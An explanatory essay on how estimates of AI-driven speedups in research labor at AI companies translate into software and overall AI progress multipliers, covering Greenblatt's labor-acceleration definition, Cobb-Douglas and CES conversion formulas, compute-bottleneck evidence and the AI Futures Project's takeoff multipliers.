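# Converting AI research labor speedups into overall AI progress multipliers

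## What is being sped up: labor, software progress and AI progress as a whole

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use it in their own work, and their current models now write most of the code for the next ones. Forecasters who want to know how much this speeds up AI progress usually start by estimating how much more productive the tools make a company's researchers and engineers. That estimate overstates the effect on AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and because part of each year's improvement comes from larger training runs, whose growth doesn't depend on how fast the staff work. Forecasters therefore have to convert the productivity estimate into one for overall AI progress, and the conversions in use come from a handful of people who publish mostly in blog posts.

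At the start of April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working as if they were 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 times in January, while AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labor, better algorithms also require compute for experiments, and better algorithms make up only 60 to 80 percent of AI progress.

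These were best guesses, given without argument, and they were soon out of date. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reported that an investigation by the AI evaluator METR had found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Even at these higher rates, the labor speedup is still much larger than the overall speedup. Cotra estimates that researchers have to work perhaps ten times faster to double the overall pace of progress.

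### From labor to software to the whole

Labor acceleration is the factor by which a company's staff would have to work faster, without AI help, to be as productive as they are with it. The software progress multiplier is the factor by which AI help speeds up improvement in software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capability. Software progress is sometimes called "algorithmic progress" or "AI R&D progress." The overall progress multiplier is the factor by which AI help speeds up AI progress as a whole, including the progress that comes from growth in training compute.

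Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labor. If a company's researchers suddenly became three times as fast, they would design and code this month's experiments in ten days and then queue for the same chips as before. They could use the spare time to choose experiments more carefully or make them need less compute, so software progress would speed up, but by less than a factor of three. As Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and without researchers there would be no experiments worth running.

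In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written later in April 2026, Greenblatt considers a case where staff work X times faster and experiment compute also grows X times. Software progress would then be X times faster too, at least at that moment and before good ideas become harder to find. AI tools provide the faster labor but not the extra compute. The most disputed number in the conversion is how much software progress speeds up when only labor does.

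Overall AI progress depends on growth in training compute as well as software progress. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover, which let a given amount of compute go further. AI tools speed up these discoveries but do little to change how fast a company acquires chips, so overall progress accelerates less than software progress does. Under Cotra's assumptions, software progress must run 2.5 to 3 times faster for capabilities to advance twice as fast.

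### Greenblatt's definition of labor acceleration

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, December 2024) gives the exact definition of labor acceleration. It is the value of Y at which a company's managers would be indifferent between keeping their AI tools and having every employee run Y times faster without them, counting only usefulness for making more powerful AI. The employees speed up at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. In the April 2026 version, they do four hours of work for every hour on the clock, at full quality and without burning out.

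Several conditions pin the number down:

- **Baseline.** The company without its tools still has the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023. The April 2026 version allows no AI at all, or only the systems of 2020. The change should matter little, since the models of early 2023 were weak help for a research engineer.
- **Spending.** The company may spend as much on running its AI assistants as it pays in salaries. Without some such cap the factor would have no fixed value, because many models can do more when they get more compute. One commenter under the post thought it unavoidable to define capability in terms of resources, since an AI might manage a task only at an absurd cost.
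- **Integration.** Staff have had a reasonable time, say six months, to build the AI into their work, and they use it broadly. Nobody improves the model itself in the meantime.

For simplicity, Greenblatt also leaves out any speedup of hardware research. Under the integration condition, a "3x AI" means a system that could make staff three times as productive once they had adapted to it, so a company in its first weeks with such a system would see a smaller gain. The April 2026 estimates instead describe the gains companies were getting at the time.

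### Measures that look similar

Several other numbers circulate under the name of "productivity uplift", and most of them come out higher for the same AI.

Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which a company would have to multiply its staff to match, without AI, what it gets from its AI tools, assuming the new hires are as skilled and well informed as current employees. A parallel factor is worth much less than the same serial factor because a larger staff has to coordinate and many research steps depend on earlier ones. Cotra pictures a tenfold serial gain as a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. From here on, "labor acceleration" means the serial kind unless stated otherwise.

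People who report on their own work may not make this distinction. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them, and how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI. METR expected higher answers to the question about copies because splitting work among people adds overhead, but the answers did not clearly show this.

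A more common mistake is to ask how much longer one's current work would take without AI. Greenblatt thought in April that the answer might be anywhere from 3 to 20 times as long, at companies where the true engineering speedup was about 1.6. This question overstates the speedup because people choose their work with the tools in mind. Suppose a researcher spends 35 hours of the week on ordinary work done without AI, and 5 hours getting an AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI the same work would have taken 135 hours, which looks like a speedup of 3.4. But without AI the researcher would never have built the dashboard. If it is worth the same as 10 hours of ordinary work, the researcher has done 45 hours' worth of work in 40, and the labor acceleration is about 1.1.

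METR researcher Kwa (2026) gives examples of such work at METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Tasks that a person lacks the skill to do alone distort the comparison even more, because the time they would take without AI has no upper limit. Comparing hours also misses any loss of quality. Greenblatt thinks code written with AI is generally sloppier and less well understood.

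In the METR survey, the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. When asked in various ways about the value of their work, which is much closer to Greenblatt's indifference test, respondents gave median gains between 1.4x and 2x. Even these value estimates may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey.

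The share of work that AI does is even harder to convert. If AI writes 90 percent of the code, each person may still get much less than ten times as much done. Greenblatt considers 90 percent automation far less useful than a tenfold labor acceleration, at least on some ways of counting the share. People still spend hours giving the AI context and checking its output, and much of research is not coding. In one case that Kwa works through, coding takes half of a researcher's time, and research needs code and everything else in fixed proportion. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher would have twice as much time for the rest, and output would double, which is the most that automating coding could achieve in this case. Kwa thinks the real proportion is more flexible, because the amount of code each Anthropic contributor merges has risen eightfold, but still infers a labor acceleration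 of only about 2.5 times.

Companies publish figures for AI's share of their R&D work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one such figure. It is useful for tracking automation over time, but no fixed rule converts it into a labor speedup.

Forecasts can depend heavily on which measure a company has in mind. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview, based on a staff survey whose details it did not publish. Greenblatt estimated the labor acceleration at about 1.55. If Anthropic had meant a true serial factor of 4, and had been right, Greenblatt would have cut the expected wait for AI that automates coding from four years to about 1.3.

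### Levels of capability

Greenblatt introduced labor acceleration to name levels of AI capability in discussions of misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Total AI progress would be a poor scale for this because it also depends on compute. Two companies could run the same model and make very different amounts of progress because one had ten times as many chips for experiments. The model would then have two ratings, even though it was equally capable and dangerous at both companies. Software progress alone would have the same problem, since compute limits it too. Greenblatt concedes that labor acceleration also depends on some outside factors, but on fewer of them.

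The table below lists the levels and his guesses about them, all from December 2024. The last column is an estimate of how long a task the AI could take on, measured in human working time.

| Level | What the AI is like | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AIs | About as smart as a fairly junior engineer (the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires), but hugely knowledgeable, very fast and persistent. Works partly alongside people and partly alone on longer tasks. Sometimes does really stupid things. | 4 hours |
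| 10x AIs | About as smart as the median engineer at a top AI company, with the same advantages or greater ones. Still somewhat less robust than a human. | 2 days |
| TEDAI | About as smart as a top human expert, and ahead of such experts almost everywhere thanks to its other advantages. Human help no longer matters. | Over 1 year |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Much more capable than humans in kind, and faster. Greenblatt declines to predict more. | No estimate |

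From halfway down the list, the names no longer include a multiplier. TEDAI stands for top-human-expert-dominating AI, which beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task that a person could do remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. The experts in the comparison can use only AI from January 2023, because an expert with access to the newer AI could tie with it by handing it everything. Greenblatt guesses that labor acceleration at this level might exceed 30, but thinks the measure is less informative once people have stopped contributing.

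He later regretted leaving out a level for AI that can fully automate AI research, which the scenario *AI 2027* calls a superhuman AI researcher. He thinks this level is probably below TEDAI, because an AI could do all of AI research and still be worse than human experts at something else, such as vision, while TEDAI can have no such deficits.

The descriptions have held up less well than the definitions. In the April 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's best internal model matched a company engineer on tasks of around 5 hours. That is slightly longer than the 4 hours he had tentatively given for 3x AIs, yet he put the actual labor acceleration at only about half of 3x. The two task lengths measure slightly different things, and he had put three question marks after the 4 hours. Still, models seem to have reached the described level of skill well before they produced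 the multiplier expected with it, so it is safer to reason from the multiplier.

### Training data made by other AIs

The definition is hard to apply to the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers use other AI models to generate training data for them and to grade their attempts. A commenter under the December 2024 post asked what would happen if a company's employees ran twice as fast but could not use earlier AIs for either job. Perhaps this kind of training would not work at all, and the company would have to use a weaker method. In that case the company would rather keep its AIs than double its employees' speed, so under a literal reading of the definition, a GPT-4.1-class model had already more than doubled the labor behind AI research. The commenter thought the definition was plainly not meant to capture this.

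Greenblatt agreed and narrowed the definition of labor acceleration to AI help with work that employees might do or would typically do. Grading and data generation count only where people would otherwise have done them. He admitted that this made the definition less precise, and offered a stricter alternative that covers only research engineering, where experiments could in principle measure the gain.

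The commenter replied that the wording could now err in the opposite direction, by missing a model that sets off very rapid progress. Such a model might be mediocre at the tasks people usually do, and so score below 2, but be extremely good at mass-producing training environments for other AIs. The commenter did not think this likely in the short term and accepted the narrower wording for now. Another suggestion in the thread was to count a model as reaching the level if it either doubled ordinary labor or made overall AI progress more than 1.5 times faster.

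This narrower definition of labor leaves out some of what AI contributes. Better AI-generated training data, for example, speeds up software progress directly. A forecast that starts from labor acceleration will miss this effect. A calculation in the other direction, like Cotra's, which infers a tenfold labor speedup from a doubled pace of progress, will attribute to labor a speedup that partly came from the data.

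## Greenblatt's arithmetic: from labor speedup to overall speedup

Greenblatt has published the conversion several times with different numbers. The versions of December 2024 and April 2026 both end with the same step. Suppose software normally accounts for a share s of AI progress, and growth in training compute for the rest. If AI help makes software progress m times faster and leaves the growth of training compute alone, then:

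overall progress multiplier = s × m + (1 − s)

As in Cotra's estimate, capability is the product of software and training compute, so their growth rates add, and speeding up one speeds up overall progress only in proportion to its share. With a software share of one half, for example, tripling the pace of software progress doubles the overall pace. Getting from labor acceleration to m is harder, and the two versions use different rules for it, as well as different shares.

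### A tax on the gain

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt put the software share at 2/5 and calculated m by reducing the gain from faster labor by a "compute bottleneck tax". If AI makes staff three times as productive, the gain is 2 over a starting rate of 1. A 25 percent tax leaves a gain of 1.5, so software progress is 2.5 times as fast and overall progress is 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6 times as fast. The table gives the overall multiplier for this and other assumptions. Its last column instead assumes that software progress speeds up by the square root of the labor acceleration, which Greenblatt also thought was a reasonable starting guess.

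| Labor acceleration | No tax | Greenblatt's guess | 50 percent tax | Square root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 1.9x |

For 10x AIs, Greenblatt gave only the result, 3.2, without a tax rate. That result requires software progress to be 6.5 times faster, which implies a tax of about 39 percent. The rate is higher than at 3x because compute becomes more of a bottleneck as labor speeds up, so each further doubling of researchers' speed helps less. He compared this to tax brackets, and his two guesses imply rates of 25 percent on the speedup up to 3x and about 43 percent on the part between 3x and 10x.

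The square root rule implies a much higher tax than either guess, equivalent to 63 percent at 3x and 76 percent at 10x. The December estimates were loose, since Greenblatt found both approaches reasonable even though, for the same 10x AIs, the square root rule gives an overall speedup of 3.2 and the other approach gives 1.9.

Greenblatt did not calculate an overall speedup for TEDAI, the level at which AI beats top human experts at nearly everything, but he mentioned seeing rough calculations that gave about 15x. With a software share of 2/5, software progress would have to be 36 times faster to produce that. If compute were not a bottleneck, a 36x labor speedup would be enough, which fits his guess that labor acceleration at this level might exceed 30x. Under the square root rule, the labor speedup would have to be about 1,300x. The calculations he saw may have used a larger software share,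 but even with a share of 2/3, software progress would have to be 22 times faster.

### The April 2026 formula

In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt instead got m from a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which output is one input raised to a power times another input raised to a power:

software progress multiplier = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here "labor" is the labor acceleration and "compute" is the factor by which experiment compute grows. AI help doesn't add chips, so compute stays at 1 when estimating the effect of that help alone. The actual pace of research also depends on compute growth. Kwa, who uses the same formula, calculates that tripling compute alone, which is roughly the growth companies now get each year, multiplies research effort by about 1.6.

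Greenblatt also used a larger software share, 2/3. At 4x labor, software progress is then about 2.15 times faster and overall progress about 1.75 times faster. He is unsure of the exponents and considers a labor exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible, with the remainder as the compute exponent. The table extends the calculation to other speedups.

| Labor acceleration | Software progress | Overall progress | Overall, labor exponent 0.3 | Overall, labor exponent 0.7 |
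|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.8x | 1.55x | 1.25x | 1.8x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.75x | 1.35x | 2.1x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.7x | 1.7x | 3.7x |
| 30x | 6.5x | 4.7x | 2.2x | 7.5x |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only as far as the last row. Beyond that, he thinks the relationship might look quite different.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress means making software progress 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labor speedup of about 5.3x. The required labor speedup is only 3.7x if the labor exponent is 0.7, but 21x if it is 0.3. Kwa's figure of 3.5x is lower than Greenblatt's because it is for doubling software progress alone, not overall progress. A fair comparison of published thresholds depends on checking which of these is meant to double.

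At 3x labor, the two versions give nearly the same overall speedup, 1.6x in December 2024 and 1.55x in April 2026. This is something of a coincidence, because the later formula has a much stronger compute bottleneck (software progress is 1.8x faster instead of 2.5x) but a larger software share that makes up for most of it. At 10x labor, the overall speedups are 3.2x and 2.7x.

The newer version is the one to use, because Greenblatt says in a footnote to the April post that the speedup modeling in an earlier post is out of date. He probably means the December 2024 post, which introduced the idea, since he attaches the footnote to a link for further discussion of labor acceleration.

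### The software share

Greenblatt doesn't derive either share, but published growth rates allow a rough check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. According to a 2024 estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, by two-thirds each year. Because growth compounds, the shares come from the logarithms of these rates, and software's share is 41 to 44 percent, close to the 2/5 that Greenblatt used in December 2024.

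A 2026 estimate that covers every stage of training puts software progress at tenfold a year, which raises the share to about 60 percent. Reaching 2/3 also requires slower growth in training compute. If training compute now grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3 times a year, tenfold software progress gives 66 percent. Greenblatt's 2/3 is therefore defensible, but it depends on the highest software estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

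The exact share matters less than the labor exponent. Greenblatt put the share at 60 to 80 percent elsewhere in April, and across that range the labor acceleration needed to double overall progress falls from 5.9x to 4.4x.

A more serious worry is that software and training compute may not be separable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute the larger the training run. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from using these two inventions in larger runs, and faster researchers could not have sped up that part.

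If half of software's two-thirds share were of this kind, only a third of AI progress would respond to faster research, and 4x labor would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.75. Cunningham and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which new algorithms improve capabilities only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Progress would then stall without more chips, however good the research. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the same history, in which companies may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because scaling up gave them a reason to look for them. With training compute fixed, researchers might look for other kinds and find them.

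### Whether labor hits a ceiling

Under a Cobb-Douglas function, more labor always helps. Ten times the labor multiplies software progress by 3.5, and the next tenfold increase does so again. Many economists would expect a function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, to be more realistic for inputs that depend on each other. With the same weights it looks like this:

software progress multiplier = (0.55 × labor^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

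The parameter ρ sets how easily labor and compute can substitute for each other. As ρ approaches zero, the function approaches Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the labor term approaches zero as labor grows, so with compute held at 1 the multiplier cannot exceed 0.45^(1/ρ). Near that limit, more research labor barely helps, and the company's progress depends on how many experiments its chips can run.

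The table compares Greenblatt's formula with three CES versions. The mildest version uses −0.155, the central estimate of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

| Labor acceleration | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.1x | 2.1x | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| 30x | 6.5x | 5.2x | 3.3x | 2.1x |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 173x | 4.9x | 2.2x |

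At 4x labor the functions are hard to tell apart. At the 1.6x that Greenblatt estimated for engineers in April, Cobb-Douglas gives 1.30 and the function with ρ at −1 gives 1.26, a difference too small for anyone to measure in research progress. But the two functions give very different results for full automation. With a software share of 2/3 and ρ at −1, unlimited labor would make overall progress only 1.8 times faster. With ρ at −0.5, doubling overall progress would take about 9x labor, and the limit would be 3.6x. A company could therefore see its AI tools speed up research as Greenblatt's formula predicts while nearing a low limit on further speedup.

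The labor exponent is therefore the bigger uncertainty for the speedups companies have today, while the shape of the function matters more for what happens after people stop doing the work. Greenblatt leans toward Cobb-Douglas, in part because a company with much slower researchers would surely make much slower progress, and it would be odd if the gains from speed stopped just above the human level.

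Skeptics have mostly borrowed their values of ρ from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument in which the research group Epoch AI used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, taken from a study of labor and capital in US manufacturing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is another way of expressing ρ. A σ of 1 is Cobb-Douglas, and any lower value implies a ceiling. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and, with Greenblatt's weights, a ceiling of 6.4x on software progress. But manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

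### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1 percent change in relative prices goes with a change of more than 1 percent in that ratio, σ is above 1, meaning companies readily replace one input with the other.

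On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58. Labor and compute would be good substitutes, better than in Greenblatt's formula, and there would be no ceiling on the gains from labor alone. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the company's largest models. This version uses research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, and its estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, making researchers faster without running more experiments would add nothing.

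The two answers conflict because the price of an experiment fell in the first version and rose in the second. Over these years the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling, so the companies were shifting their spending toward the cheaper input, as they would if compute could replace researchers. The second version uses the price of an experiment near the frontier, which rose even faster than the price of researchers. That the companies still shifted their spending toward experiments suggests they could not do without them.

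Neither version is clearly better. If raw compute were the right input, as the first version assumes, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the result, but it does so drastically. The second version relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

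Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the regressions if it were off by the same factor every year, but it would distort both if the true ratio changed over the decade.

The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate them differently, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on how much additional labor alone can speed up progress. At 0.89 (a ρ of about −0.12), the ceiling would be several hundred times the normal pace, so it would hardly matter. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

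Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) with seven other economists and AI researchers. It described their earlier findings as inconclusive and gave no new estimate of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still cited the 2025 paper for the possibility that experiment compute is a bottleneck, and left the question to future research.

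The September paper offers a way to check Greenblatt's exponents. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a labor exponent of about 1/3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) uses a compute exponent of about 2/3, which implies much the same labor exponent. A labor exponent of 1/3 is near the bottom of Greenblatt's plausible range. At that value, 4x labor would speed up overall progress by only 1.4 times, and doubling the speed of overall progress would take nearly 16x labor.

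Greenblatt's exponent, however, applies to making researchers faster, while salaries pay for more of them. Adding staff helps less than speeding them up by the same factor, so the exponent for serial labor should be higher than the spending share. If doubling the staff is only as useful as making the existing staff 1.6 times faster, a spending share of 1/3 corresponds to a serial exponent of about 0.5, close to Greenblatt's 0.55. The 1.6 figure is a guess, so the spending data support his exponent only weakly.

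Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, which would be expensive, or making the trial cheaper by using AI labor instead of people. The cheapest option is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers could narrow down the exponents but would say little about a ceiling, because even doubling serial speed gives similar results without a ceiling (1.46x under Cobb-Douglas) and with one (1.38x with ρ at −1).

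## The AI Futures Project's multipliers for automated research

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* runs from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence, so the project needed multipliers for AI well beyond the range where Greenblatt trusts his formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated these multipliers in *Takeoff Forecast* from small surveys and their own guesses.

The AI Futures Project's multiplier is the number of weeks a leading AI company would need, without help from any AI released after 2024, to make the software progress it makes in one week with its current AI. Neither version of the company may expand its compute by more than about 1 percent, so this is a software progress multiplier. The company without AI help may still use models in a fixed role, such as generating training data, which avoids the problem commenters found in Greenblatt's definition.

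| Milestone | What the AI can do | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder, but is much faster and more numerous | 5x | 3.7x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all of AI research | 25x | 17x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250x | 167x |
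| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000x | 1,334x |

The last column uses Greenblatt's software share of 2/3.

### How a 100x coding speedup becomes 5x

A superhuman coder finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and 5 percent of the company's compute is enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding as a whole would go about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The gain in overall progress therefore depends on how well a company can use much faster coding to make more progress with the same chips.

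| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Compute can move to the most urgent project | 1.5x to 3x |
| Researchers shift to smaller experiments and to work that needs little compute | 1.2x to 2x |
| AI catches bugs before a run and stops runs early | 1.2x to 2x |
| Each experiment tests more variables | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Copies of one AI have the same blind spots | 0.8x to 1x |

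The way companies divide their chips has the largest effect. A team that had all the compute instead of a fifth of it might go only 1.5 times faster today, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and might go 5 times faster.

Together the effects come to 5.8x (90 percent range: 3.4x to 10x), which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5x. That is high for AI that speeds up only coding, since under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 5 times faster requires speeding up labor about 19x across all research work.

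### Three estimates for a superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a 5x multiplier for the superhuman coder. When they applied the same method to the superhuman AI researcher, adding effects such as better choice of experiments, they got 417x. They rejected this as too high and acknowledged that the result also counts against their 5x estimate.

They put more trust in a chain of estimates that starts with the existing staff working 30 times faster:

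| Change to the company | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster with the same compute | 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 52 |
| The AIs are less diverse than a human staff | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 |

The 7x in the first row is based on an estimate of how much a compute shortage would slow researchers. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60 percent of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because they thought frontier research depended more on compute. From that figure, they extrapolated that a thirtyfold cut would reduce speed to 22 percent, and 30 times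 22 percent is about 7. The formula in their footnote gives 26 percent and a multiplier near 8, but the error hardly affects the result.

If a tenfold cut in compute leaves 40 percent of the speed, the compute exponent in a Cobb-Douglas function is about 0.4 and the labor exponent about 0.6. The labor exponent is close to Greenblatt's 0.55, but the agreement is weak evidence because the 40 percent was Kokotajlo and Lifland's own adjustment. Using the poll's 60 percent instead would raise the labor exponent to 0.78 and double the end result to about 50x.

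The 7x may also be too high. The same six people said that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times faster, so they expected to lose much more from a cut than to gain from an increase. A Twitter poll with 185 responses also found modest gains from extra compute, with a median between 1.2x and 2x. If compute matters more as it gets scarcer, cutting it from a tenth to a thirtieth would slow research more than the extrapolation assumes.

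The factor of 3 for more workers is a guess about what the extra labor could do, such as watching experiments as they run and thinking longer about each design. The factor of 2.5 for quality comes from asking eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely with people as good as its best would make progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed entirely with people as good as its median. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, so they used the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. They call the diversity penalty, which halves the total, a wild guess.

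The remaining estimate uses Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024. The interviewees imagined that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills and 30 times the speed, while compute kept growing as usual. They thought overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland took about 5x as the middle of that range, doubled it to get the multiplier for software progress alone, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality, which gave 24x after rounding. The doubling assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress. With Greenblatt's share of 2/3, the result would be about 17x.

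Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two survey methods agreed so closely, and settled on 25x. But both methods use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, and the forecasters chose the other adjustments themselves.

The individual interviews also show how uncertain the 5x is. One researcher thought 60 years of progress would fit into 3 years, while another expected 3 years of progress to take 2. A third expected the first 3 years of progress to go 10 times faster, but the first 10 years only about 3 times faster. That answer includes the effect of good ideas running out, which the AI Futures Project's multiplier is meant to exclude. Forethought notes that the interviewees came from its own networks and best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

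The two highest multipliers rest on even less evidence. The eight researchers estimated a 3.25x gap between a company of the best researchers and a company of median ones when considering only research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such gaps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25x by 10 to get 250x, then multiplied that result by a rough factor of 8 for superintelligence. The estimates assume that taste keeps improving at a similar rate far above the human range.

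### Amdahl's law

A common objection to such large multipliers is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes 10 percent of a process's time and doesn't speed up, the whole process can get at most 10 times faster, however fast the other steps become. AI research might have several steps like this, such as collecting data from people.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law limits how fast a company can repeat its current process, but that AI could also improve what the process produces. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments, and AI can't speed that up. The law then limits the speedup to 2x. But if AI picks experiments that researchers learn three times as much from, the company makes three times as much progress without running any of them faster.

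The reply is logically sound, but how much it matters depends on how much better than people AI can get at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the room for improvement is at least 1,000x, because they see no sign of a limit among the best human researchers. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about this. One thought many people already choose experiments very well and that noise in the results limits any further gain. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better choices could matter a lot.

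### The slow company

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland reason about the speedup from full automation without estimating separate factors. The argument, mainly Greenblatt's, compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute, measured in Nvidia H100 AI chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
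| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a human, so its researchers experience 50 years in one calendar year.

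The argument assumes that SlowCorp would achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp would in its year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total in at most a tenth of the time. The argument also assumes that AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp by at least as much as NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp, since it has the same 50-fold advantage in time, a larger increase in staff and better researchers. Unless something about today's human speed makes further gains unusually small, AutomatedCorp should make software progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20x for software progress, or about 14x for overall progress using his software share of 2/3.

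Anyone who expects full automation to help only a little therefore has to explain why being 50 times slower would hurt so much more than being 50 times faster would help. Greenblatt considers several possible reasons:

- Extra staff help less and less as a company grows. He allows for this by making SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger.
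- People need time to get started, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. He accepts that this makes SlowCorp look somewhat worse than it should, and suggests giving it two weeks.
- SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only gains more people at a level that NormalCorp already has. If a few exceptional people drive most progress, the loss matters more than the gain.
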